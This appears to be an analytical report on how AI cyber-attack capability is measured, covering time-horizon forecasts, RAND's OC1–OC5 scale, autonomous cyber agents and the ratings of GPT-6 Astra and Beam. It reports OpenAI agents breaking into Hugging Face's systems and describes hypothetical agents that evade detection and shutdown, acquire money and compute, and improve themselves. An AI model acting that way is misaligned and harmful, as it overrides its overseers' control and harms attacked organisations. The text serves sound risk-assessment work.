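The growth rate is probably more trustworthy than the number of hours. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes earlier work that applied METR's method to five other sets of cyber tasks. In June 2025 that work gave the best models a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes, when AISI's figure was over an hour. Yet it found that the horizon doubled about every five months, close to AISI's later estimate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that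 a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which involved ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. If someone overestimates every task's duration by the same factor, a claim that a model "can do three-hour tasks" will be overstated by that factor, but the doubling time will be unaffected.

Duration and required experience are also different kinds of difficulty, so a long time horizon doesn't guarantee expert skill. An expert may need only an hour for a problem that a beginner would never solve, and a long task may be mostly familiar work that takes patience. GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks almost without fail but failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks, so most of those failures must have come on tasks that take an expert less than eight hours.

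### Narrow skills and broad skills

The Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* distinguishes narrow technical skills from broad agentic skills. A narrow skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing an exploit for it, applies to one subject and has a well-defined goal, so it is clear whether an attempt has succeeded. A broad skill applies to open-ended work that involves many kinds of information and has no sharp line between success and failure. The institute's examples include choosing targets for a ransomware attack, keeping up a conversation with someone the attacker wants to deceive, and laundering the proceeds.

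AISI's four levels measure narrow skills, using a set of tasks it calls its "narrow cyber suite". The tasks cover subjects such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Because the goal is a flag, the agent doesn't have to decide what is worth taking or when to stop. By contrast, an agent that has copied ten thousand files from a company's network has to judge whether they include the one its operator wanted.

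The word "expert" can mislead here because it describes a person. Someone with ten years in security has probably learned much that these tasks don't test, such as which systems a business can't do without or how its staff react to an odd request. People learn these broad skills alongside the narrow ones that the tasks do test, so an employer can reasonably infer one from the other. A model may have learned the narrow skills from many practice problems with clear answers, in which case the inference is much weaker.

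The boundary between narrow skills and planning is not perfectly sharp. The Golden Gate Institute acknowledges that the most advanced narrow skills may need strategic decisions and long chains of reasoning. During a 12-hour task, an agent has to decide which ideas to try and when to abandon one, which is a kind of planning, even though someone else has chosen the target and the objective.

### From expert tasks to a whole operation

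An agent that is expert at each task in an attack may still be unable to run the whole attack. It may not succeed reliably at expert tasks, and the tasks may not cover every skill an operation requires. The agent may also be unable to do on a live network what it can do in isolation, and putting the tasks together may take further skill.

A success rate of 73 per cent is an average over tasks, so it does not establish reliability. It could come from a model that succeeds about three times in four at every task, or from one that always solves about three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. In an operation with ten expert steps, the first model would complete every step on the first try about 4 per cent of the time. With up to five independent attempts at each step, it would complete the operation about 99 per cent of the time. Retrying would not help the second model, which would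 fail any operation that included a step it couldn't do. An assessor needs the results for each task to tell the two models apart.

AISI says that its tasks "cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real-world cyberattacks". Irregular's results show how uneven a model's skills can be. On the firm's short, well-defined challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly both at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated attacks on networks. It scored only 52 per cent at evasion, or avoiding detection, compared with its predecessor's 51. A defended network could detect and stop such an agent at any stage of an attack.

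Skill at an isolated task also doesn't carry over fully to a real intrusion. Test designers have usually chosen the target machine, while an intruder has to work out which of several hundred is worth attacking. Astra scored 100 per cent on Irregular's well-defined exploitation challenges but 38 per cent on FrontierCyber, which uses real products that may have no flaw to find. Real products may also be harder to break into, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the lack of hints.

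The most doubtful assumption is that joining the tasks needs no further skill. Someone has to select the tasks, put them in order and use the result of one in the next. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's simulated networks, the speaker says an agent has to backtrack and to reuse a weakness found in one part of the network in another. An agent could solve every task in AISI's collection without reusing a weakness this way, because each task is separate.

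The open-weight models provide some evidence that this skill is distinct. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels, but on AISI's simulated corporate network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cautions that it cannot tell from a stalled model's progress whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of the plan.

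Skill at isolated tasks and skill at running whole operations may improve together. The Decoder reports that AISI regards the cyber abilities of recent models as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Such gains should help with both. If so, a high score on expert tasks is a useful sign, though not proof, that a model may be able to run an operation. The sign would be least reliable for a model whose developer had trained it heavily on such tasks.

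An agent may not need expert skill to run an operation. The version of Mythos Preview that failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks took over AISI's simulated corporate network in three attempts out of ten. On a network with old software and reused passwords, every step may require only apprentice-level skill. An agent that remembers which passwords it has tried on which machines might do better there than one that writes excellent exploits but loses track of where it has been.

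## What a campaign is, and how agents are compared with human attack groups

An agent that takes over one company's network has completed an operation. The top levels of most scales are about campaigns, a term that writers on cyber agents use loosely, so an invented example may help define it. Suppose a government will start negotiating fishing rights with a neighbouring country in eight months and wants to know the smallest quota the neighbour would accept. The government's intelligence service has a cyber agent.

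### From a task to a campaign

A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can check. For example, the service might give the agent a locked file from the law firm that advises the neighbour and ask the agent to open it. The agent can do this without knowing that the file is related to fish.

For an operation, the service might ask the agent to copy the law firm's advice on the talks. This is one objective against one target, but it takes a connected series of steps, which the agent now has to put in order. It needs a foothold before it can look for the right lawyer's files, and if they are not where it expected, it has to use what it has learned about the network to look elsewhere. Someone else has already chosen the law firm as the target.

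A campaign consists of several operations, sustained over weeks or longer and coordinated towards a wider aim. This time the service tells the agent only to find out the neighbour's lowest acceptable quota and to keep that information current until the talks end. Possible targets include the law firm, the fisheries ministry, the fishing fleet's trade association and the institute that counts the fish. The agent has to decide which are worth the risk and which to try first. If a letter in the association's files shows which official drafts the ministry's figures, the agent should change its plans for the ministry.

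Coordination distinguishes a campaign from a large number of operations. If a criminal group attacks 500 small businesses in the same way over two months, and the outcome at one business never affects what the group does at another, it is repeating one operation rather than running a campaign, even though the attacks are numerous and last long enough.

Campaigns also last much longer than the technical work in them. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, March 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives average times for parts of real attacks. Intruders take about 48 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, and about three days to copy data out. Campaigns last months or years. The campaign that reached its victims through the software supplier SolarWinds ran for roughly 9 to 15 months.

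Over eight months the fisheries ministry will replace machines, change passwords and fix flaws, and defenders may block the computers the agent routes its traffic through. The attacker has to keep renewing its access and infrastructure, which is hard for human groups too. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the same report, cites Jon Bateman's analysis of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine. Within weeks of the invasion, the attackers had used up their initial technical resources and turned to cruder, more opportunistic methods.

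The agent may also have to wait. If it gets into the ministry's mail in the third month, copies everything at once and is noticed, the neighbour can change its negotiating position, and the stolen figures become worthless. Waiting ten weeks might be the best move, but a capture-the-flag task would never reward it. Ee and colleagues note that state espionage teams may put judgement ahead of speed to avoid getting caught, and that such judgement is considerably harder to benchmark. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects arguments that attackers have the advantage, including that they choose their targets, timing and goals, but an agent whose operator makes all three choices has not shown that it can make them itself.

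Many writers use "campaign" to mean just a long operation. Ee and colleagues give the example of an attacker who breaks into a web server, moves through the victim's network and gains higher privileges. Just Security uses the word for the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying security-clearance files. The breach took patience and upkeep, but as described it had one main target and one objective. A claim that an agent can run "campaigns" may therefore mean only that it can keep going for a long time.

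### RAND's five categories

Ee and colleagues grade agents on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which RAND examined how well AI developers would have to protect their models' weights (the learned numbers that encode what a model can do) from different kinds of thieves. The scale's five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, sort attacks by the resources behind them.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with |
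|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
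| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The definitions have stayed the same since. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them in its study for RAND of how to protect the know-how behind AI models.

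RAND grades operations, and its category titles are only examples of who might carry them out. An operation by a capable hacker group is OC3 if the group spends months on one victim, but OC2 if the attack is low priority. The leading states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The summary by Ee and colleagues blurs the distinction between operations and attackers by matching categories to countries, which RAND's definitions don't do. Its examples include Iran and North Korea for OC4 and the United States, China and Russia for OC5.

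Each category describes the resources for a single operation, so even an OC5 grade doesn't directly show that an attacker can coordinate several. We can safely assume that a state can, because an organisation that runs a hundred operations a year must have some way of deciding between them. An agent that has matched one of those operations may still be unable to coordinate several.

RAND defines its categories as cumulative, so each includes the capabilities of those below it. This is a reasonable simplification for organisations, since one that can pay a hundred specialists can also pay one. It is less reasonable for agents, whose skills are uneven. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, and they are unevenly spaced, with budget limits that rise by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100.

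OC3 is a particularly mixed category, so "OC3-level" doesn't describe a single set of skills. It includes both ransomware gangs and disgruntled researchers who steal from their own employers. Such a researcher has far less money and expertise than a gang, but she already has access. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

The scale is also hard to apply from evidence. RAND's experts scored 38 ways of stealing a model's weights from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) at each level, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. They gave finding and exploiting individual zero-days a 2 at OC2, a 4 at OC3 and a 5 at OC4. Ee and colleagues list the same skill as a sign of OC4 or above. If the service's agent found a zero-day in the law firm's software, one assessor could reasonably call that OC3 and another OC4. The experts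 also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, which is unsurprising because the best operations often stay secret.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

Ee and colleagues write about "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", or HACCAs, which could start and carry out sustained attacks on well-defended networks without human supervision, at OC3 or above. Their report describes that minimum as the work of ten hackers with up to a million dollars, which matches RAND's figures. Just Security states it more loosely, as the work of "tens" of hackers with at least a million dollars.

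They set the minimum at OC3 for two reasons. They believe operations at that level change from "opportunistic attacks to strategic campaigns with significant impact", lasting months and seriously damaging well-defended targets. Such operations can also achieve state goals such as high-priority espionage or a hidden foothold in infrastructure for use in a later conflict.

The second reason is convincing, but the first depends on what counts as a campaign. Their example is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a single company. The skill, length and damage of one operation clearly increase at OC3, but none of that requires an attacker to choose between targets or to use one operation to guide another. OC3 is a sensible place to start worrying, but an agent could reach it without having coordinated a campaign.

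A HACCA needs two sets of capabilities. Its offensive cyber capabilities let it conduct multi-stage attacks, evade detection and keep its access for weeks or longer. Its operational capabilities let it set up, maintain and expand the organisation behind the attacks. Ee and colleagues break the work of staying in business into five core tactics:

- establishing and maintaining the computers and networks on which the agent runs
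- coordinating and commanding many copies of the agent
- acquiring computing power and money
- evading detection and shutdown
- adapting to new defences and improving its own capabilities

An agent working alone would need all five. One working for the intelligence service could leave some to the service, which might rent the machines and restart the agent after a shutdown. But each human contribution makes the attack easier to trace to the service. Money and machines may be harder for an agent to get than passwords. Ee and colleagues cite tests published in 2025 in which agents could set up rented computers but failed every identity check.

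None of the five tactics is about choosing targets or deciding when to stop. Ee and colleagues expect these agents to interpret broad objectives and work out their own approach, but the list mostly describes how an agent would survive. An agent could be very good at paying its bills and evading shutdown but still waste eight months on a target of little value, such as a fisheries institute.

### The forecast for 2028 to 2030

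To estimate when HACCAs might become feasible, Ee and colleagues extend the growth of models' 50 per cent time horizons. Their target is 192 hours of skilled human work, which they treat as a month. If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every d months, it will reach the target after

d × log₂(192/h) months.

The forecast for operational capabilities uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on these tasks. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach 192 hours after 4.9 doublings, in late 2028. The forecast for offensive capabilities uses AISI's cyber tasks, with a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 and a doubling time of eight months. That horizon would reach 192 hours after 7.2 doublings, in the spring of 2030.

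Ee and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and offer it as a sketch. It assumes that growth continues at the same rate, that the tasks resemble a HACCA's work, and that a 50% success rate and a one-month horizon are enough.

Later evidence suggests that the growth rate used for cyber tasks was too low. AISI estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. If the 50 per cent horizon doubled at the same rate, the calculation would give the spring of 2028, two years earlier. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of even that trend.

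Requiring higher reliability, which matters when an attacker may get only one chance at a well-defended target, pushes the date back again. GPT-5.2's horizon falls to 55 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. If the 80 per cent horizon grows at the newer rate from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes on AISI's tasks in September 2025, it would reach 192 hours in mid-2029, which is within the original range. Some steps need less reliability, however. Ee and colleagues point out that attackers developing an exploit can often retry without consequence, so a cheap agent that usually fails may still be useful.

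A one-month horizon also looks short compared with OC3, where ten people working for four months do 40 months of work. Many copies of an agent could divide that work, so no single copy would need a 40-month horizon, but something would have to coordinate them. Ee and colleagues say that existing tasks don't cover multi-agent coordination, long-term secrecy or changing strategy against an opponent. If a HACCA needs all of these abilities, it can't arrive until the last of them has been developed.

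The delay could last several years. Ee and colleagues report METR's finding that horizons for ordinary computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, though both seemed to double at a similar rate. Reconnaissance will probably depend heavily on ordinary computer use. At seven months per doubling, a gap of that size would take three to four years to close.

The newer results are good reason to expect agents to have the technical skills before 2030, but they can't confirm it, because AISI's tasks are all far shorter than a month. They are weak evidence about whether agents will meet the rest of the definition.

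### What a match with a human group shows

The people and money in RAND's definitions describe the human groups that agents are compared with. An OC3 operation is about as capable as one that ten professionals could carry out in several months with up to a million dollars. If the service's agent did the same in a week for $900 of computing, the operation would still be at OC3, even though an amateur could afford it. The low cost affects who can afford to attack, which matters a great deal to the law firm, but it is separate from what the agent can do.

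Cost was never a reliable guide to human attackers either. RAND points out that a state that already has the tools and infrastructure pays much less for another attack than it would cost to mount one from scratch. Lohn, of Georgetown University, notes that cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude, the same range as the budget limits from OC1 to OC5. The first HACCAs may not be cheap either. Ee and colleagues think the initial set-up might need tens to hundreds of advanced AI chips. If the models are very large, at first only attackers at OC4 and OC5 could run an agent, even though its own operations might be no better than OC3.

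A group also has resources that a model's test results cannot show. Atlantic Council's *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (2021) divides an offensive capability into five parts: finding flaws and writing exploits, developing malware, technical command and control, managing operations, and training and support. Separate hacking tasks mostly test the first. At the higher levels, attackers also have spies and people who can enter buildings. RAND's experts scored OC3 at 1, OC4 at 3 and OC5 at 5, both for getting a candidate hired by the target and for getting past its physical access controls. An agent limited to software can't enter a building, so at OC4 and OC5 it could match only part of what the group does.

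This can make a test overstate or understate how well an agent would do in practice. The testers provide the computing power, the connection and usually the target, so an agent working alone, which would have to obtain these itself, might do worse than its test result. But the testers don't provide the informant who tells the intelligence service which lawyer to watch, so the same agent might do better if it worked for the service.

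Suppose the agent obtains the neighbour's lowest quota, as a team of ten people would have. It might have planned as the team does, by working out who was likely to know the figure and going there quietly. Or a thousand copies of it might have broken into every organisation connected with fishing, copied everything and searched for the number. The team has to choose its targets because it has only ten people, but the agent may not have to. The same result is therefore weaker evidence of strategic reasoning when it comes from an agent. Knowing the number of targets isn't enough to show that the agent reasoned strategically, either. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude had about thirty targets, but that number doesn't show who chose them.

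Ee and colleagues could reply that they are measuring a threat. The ministry loses its secret either way, so a defender has little reason to care whether the attacker reasoned its way in or tried every possible route. They could add that trying every route would not meet their definition, because a HACCA has to stay inside well-defended networks for weeks or months, and a thousand noisy copies would soon alert somebody. An agent that met the whole definition would have to choose where to risk detection and change its approach when defenders responded, which is much of what planning involves.

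The reply is a good defence of the definition, since the method hardly matters once the ministry has lost the file. The method does matter for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that succeeded through sheer volume against careless targets may fail against a watchful one, where a good planner might succeed. The part of the definition that excludes sheer volume also has the least evidence behind it, because neither set of tasks in the forecast requires an agent to stay hidden for months from people who are looking for it.

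## Developers' risk thresholds and the rating of GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing an AI model, a company has to decide how closely to guard it, who may use it and which requests it should refuse. Some developers tie these decisions to thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they must add safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", its highest threshold for cyber capability. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical without being able to plan and run a campaign, and most of the published evidence doesn't address whether Astra can do so.

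### Where developers draw the line

AISI's "practitioner" level is a grade of difficulty, and no one is required to act when a model reaches it. A developer's risk threshold marks the point at which it expects its existing safeguards to stop being enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because it could do damage from inside the laboratory. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, so a reference to an OpenAI "cyber level" is ambiguous unless it names the document.

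The starting point of High is less clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier revision, objects that the High threshold for cyber "sounds pretty vague". The threshold also depends on AI "automating" the work, although AI could make human attackers far more dangerous before it automates anything. The commentary adds that Critical "sounds extremely high".

A developer may reasonably treat a model as having crossed a risk threshold before being sure that it has. Suppose adding extra safeguards means a loss of 1 unit, and omitting them means a loss of 20 units if the model has the capability. If p is the probability that it does, the expected loss from omitting them is 20p, so the safeguards are worth adding once p exceeds 5 per cent. A rating made on this basis may mean only that the developer couldn't rule out the capability. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*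 (2026), for example, OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion. An AISI report that a model solves expert tasks should instead rest on the model having solved them.

Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, defines its cyber levels by what releasing a model would change. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two of these levels. A model is Limited if it causes no material shift in the balance between attack and defence and no material growth in threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". A model is Critical if it contributes decisively to a catastrophic attack on critical infrastructure or to a broad weakening of defences, and attackers could not have achieved the same result with an existing open model or a poorly safeguarded frontier model.

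OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do, so a rival's release doesn't affect it. Under Reflection's rules, the same model could be Critical in March and Limited in June if somebody else published an equally capable one in May. Reflection's approach makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model protects few people if anyone can already download an equally capable one, but it works less well over a series of releases. If eight models in a row each improve on the best open model by 10 per cent on some measure of attack skill, none might look like a material change, but the last would score more than twice as high as the model the series started from.

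### Two routes to Critical

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first, called the exploit route here, is that without human help it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. The second, called the strategy route here, is that, with just a high-level goal to work from, it can invent "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish.

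Meeting either condition is enough for a Critical rating, so the rating doesn't show which one a model met. OpenAI would have to rate a model Critical if it satisfied the exploit condition, even if it were hopeless at strategy. The same rating would apply to a model that could get into a well-defended ministry by persuading a clerk to reset a password, and reach its target files without using a zero-day.

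The "or" is sensible for OpenAI's purposes, because its safeguards have to stop malicious users from doing either thing, and waiting until a model could do both would be reckless. But anyone who wants to know whether a Critical model can plan a campaign needs separate evidence about strategy.

Careful assessors could also read several words in the conditions differently, including "many". A model that can break two products does not threaten many systems if each product counts as one system, but it does if each installed copy counts, because a flaw in a popular browser exposes every computer that runs it.

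"Hardened" can describe software with all its protections switched on, or an organisation whose staff watch the network and respond to intruders. Testers can attack the software in a laboratory over a weekend, but the organisation is much harder to reproduce. The "target" of a strategy more naturally means the organisation.

"Novel" is even harder to judge. Almost every intrusion combines familiar steps in a slightly new way, so a lenient assessor would count almost all of them as novel, while a strict one who required a plan that no attacker had ever used would fail most human professionals. Memorisation is also harder to rule out for a strategy than for an exploit, because a vulnerability usually has a disclosure date that an assessor can compare with the end of the model's training data, and a strategy usually doesn't.

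"High-level" goals can differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. "Take control of this browser" gives the target and the result but leaves out the method, while "Find out the lowest fishing quota our neighbour would accept" also leaves the agent to work out whom to attack. An assessor who accepts goals like the first as high-level could place a model on the strategy route without ever seeing it choose a target.

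### How OpenAI reached the rating

On 7 August, OpenAI said for the first time that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It based this conclusion on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI acted before the evidence was complete, as a precautionary threshold should require. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

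On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gave two reasons for tighter controls: the early evidence about Astra, and an incident in which other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* more mildly describes the company as "looking to evolve" the framework.

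OpenAI rated Astra under the existing definition, which its September documents repeat. On 18 November it published safeguards for three stages (research, internal use and external release), as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For example, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These safeguards govern how OpenAI handles a model and don't set the risk thresholds. If the rewriting changes the two conditions, a later model's Critical rating won't be comparable with Astra's.

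OpenAI had at first been unable to rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, but by 1 September it believed that Astra did. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can write exploits for given vulnerabilities. The benchmark has 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has five attempts. The 16 checkpoints range from reaching the faulty code to running code of the agent's choice. If the agent runs code of its choice in any attempt, the flaw scores 1. Otherwise, it scores the number of different checkpoints reached, divided by 16. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

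A perfect score on this measure doesn't establish reliability. A model with an independent 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt would get full marks on about 97 per cent of the flaws. The bigger problem is that all 41 flaws were already public, and Astra's training data may have included them. OpenAI describes an attempt in which Astra failed to build an exploit from a flaw catalogued in 2023, then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that instead. This was resourceful, but it relied on memory of a published flaw.

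OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. It reports that Astra ran arbitrary code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits.

The newer set addresses most of the worry about memorised flaws. It doesn't show skill with a range of software, because both sets use V8 and a model that knew V8 deeply would do well on both. For the exploit route, the two zero-days are better evidence than either score, because OpenAI's definition requires the model to find the flaw and the benchmark supplies it.

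Two other tests cover more kinds of software. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on software like that in its internal systems, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Astra did best against runtimes, the programs that run other programs, where it solved four of five challenges, but it solved only one of three against the proxies that control what leaves a network. In SRE-Bench, agents have to reverse-engineer 262 compiled programs. With four tries at each, Astra solved 99.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7 per cent. The designers wrote the underlying software privately, so the models probably did not solve the tasks from memory.

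OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, a few common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. They could supervise for safety and check the results but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the released version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system.

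This is the best evidence for the exploit route, because the products were real, nobody had planted a flaw, and Astra had to find the weaknesses as well as exploit them. People made one contribution that mattered. They noticed that the first browser build was too weak and asked Astra to adapt the attack. This was a small intervention, since the request contained no technical idea, but without it Astra might have stopped with an exploit that failed on ordinary users' computers.

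The rating affected who could use these skills. Under its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of test requests to create a demonstration exploit. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's arrangement for approved defenders, it completed 92 per cent. An outsider who tested only the version with default safeguards would seriously underestimate the model's capabilities.

### How much of the evidence concerns strategy

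OpenAI doesn't specify which condition Astra meets. It says Astra can discover new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This description closely matches the exploit condition and doesn't mention devising strategies from a high-level goal.

The expert tests involved some planning, because an agent that uses dozens of subagents to attack a browser for 41 hours has to divide up the work and decide when to abandon an idea. But OpenAI had chosen the product and the result it wanted, so the agent did not have to decide whether the browser was worth attacking or what to do with the computer afterwards.

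The system card mentions campaigns mainly where it explains OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI assesses malicious use "at the operation and campaign level" and considers three catastrophes: an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial controls, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. For each, it examines whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that attackers need, including the effort of sustaining an intrusion. A model could reduce all four while its user supplied the strategy, for example by providing excellent exploits to an intelligence service that already had a plan.

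More direct evidence has to come from tests of whole operations. AISI has tested the Astra models on simulated networks, and Irregular ran a suite called CyScenarioBench. Astra's written reasoning might also help show whether the model was planning, although AISI found this reasoning more compressed than that of Astra's predecessor.

### What Irregular found

Irregular worked with OpenAI on its assessment, so the assessment is external but not entirely independent. Irregular used CyScenarioBench as well as FrontierCyber and the Atomic Challenges, which are short, well-defined tasks. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the agent has to carry an attack through several stages, adapt its plan and recover from failures.

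Across all difficulty levels, Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but both failed all seven Elite ones. Some challenges can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic set-up, so not every success involved a zero-day. Still, Irregular describes several new flaws that Astra found and exploited. One let an attacker run commands on servers that use a popular open-source database, including its latest release. Another let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

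The CyScenarioBench results are the most relevant to strategy. Average success rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for Astra, and the number of scenarios solved at least once rose from six to nine. If each scenario counts equally, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on about 45 per cent of attempts at the scenarios it could solve, and Astra on about 66 per cent, so Astra was also more reliable on the scenarios it could solve. This is real progress in coordinating the steps of an operation, but it does not meet the strategy condition, because the scenarios' designers set the objective and, as Reflection explains, the tests do not include hardened real-world targets.

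Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evasion. Evasion matters much more for the strategy route than for the exploit route, because an agent can write an exploit in a laboratory where nobody is trying to detect the agent.

Irregular and OpenAI report different results against hardened targets, but the reports are compatible because the targets and conditions differed. Irregular observed no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, while OpenAI reports that Astra broke the official release of a browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, whereas Irregular's tests had no public internet. OpenAI's browser attack escaped the sandbox. In the browser attack that Irregular describes, the sandbox was switched off, so the exploit would not have been enough against an ordinary installation. Both organisations withhold the product names, so outsiders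 can't check whether "hardened" and "fully hardened" refer to the same standard.

Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests show that it can carry out such attacks, but not how often it would succeed against other products. Its failures in Irregular's tests show that success isn't routine, but seven Elite challenges are a small sample. Even with an independent 35 per cent chance of solving each one, Astra would fail all seven about 5 per cent of the time.

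Whether Astra meets the condition depends mainly on the word "many". OpenAI's expert tests covered two hardened products, and Irregular's results give reason to doubt that the skill extends to most others. Treating the condition as met is a judgement, and probably the right one for deciding on safeguards, because a false alarm would do far less harm than a missed threat. For rating Astra's capability, there is strong evidence that it can break some hardened software by itself, but much weaker evidence that it can devise new strategies against hardened organisations.

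### A lower rating from the same suites

In November 2026 Reflection released an open-weight model called Beam and rated its cyber risk as Limited. The assessment drew on two of the three suites that Irregular had used for Astra, omitting FrontierCyber. The table shows both models' results, but the Atomic Challenges percentages are only roughly comparable because Beam's set had 40 challenges and Astra's had 22.

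| Test or rating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved | No result |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% average success | 59% average success | No scenario completed |
| Atomic Challenges, range across categories | 51–94% | 52–100% | 43–60% |
| Developer's cyber rating | High | Critical | Limited |

Beam and Astra probably received different ratings mostly because they differ in skill. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks but had not shown the autonomy "needed to plan and execute realistic cyber operations". This conclusion addresses planning more directly than anything in OpenAI's summary of Astra.

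Reflection also ran 50 challenges itself, 10 from CyScenarioBench and 40 from Atomic, and allowed Beam up to 1,000 commands on each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one. Most of the open-weight models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, yet Beam solved the second-highest number of hard ones. An assessor who saw only the easy results would have ranked Beam too low, which is another sign that these difficulty levels are not cumulative for AI models.

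Reflection concedes that its scaffold was not tuned for cybersecurity and that a better one might raise the scores, though it doubts that the scaffold explains the failures on CyScenarioBench. It also considers strong results on such tests necessary but not sufficient evidence of a real-world threat. If that is right, the suite is better at ruling out a high level than at establishing one. Beam's failures are fairly good evidence that, as tested, it can't run a realistic operation alone. Astra's successes remove that reason for doubt, but they don't prove that it could run such an operation against a hardened target.

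The ratings are also based on different comparisons. OpenAI measured Astra against a fixed description, while Reflection's Limited rating depends partly on how Beam compares with other open-weight models, some of which do better on these tests. Beam could therefore improve considerably and still be rated Limited if other open-weight models improved too.

Reflection is less able than OpenAI to correct a mistaken rating. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that users reach only through a developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw a model once the misuse becomes clear. Reflection can't withdraw copies of Beam that people have already downloaded.

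## Tests of whole attacks on simulated networks

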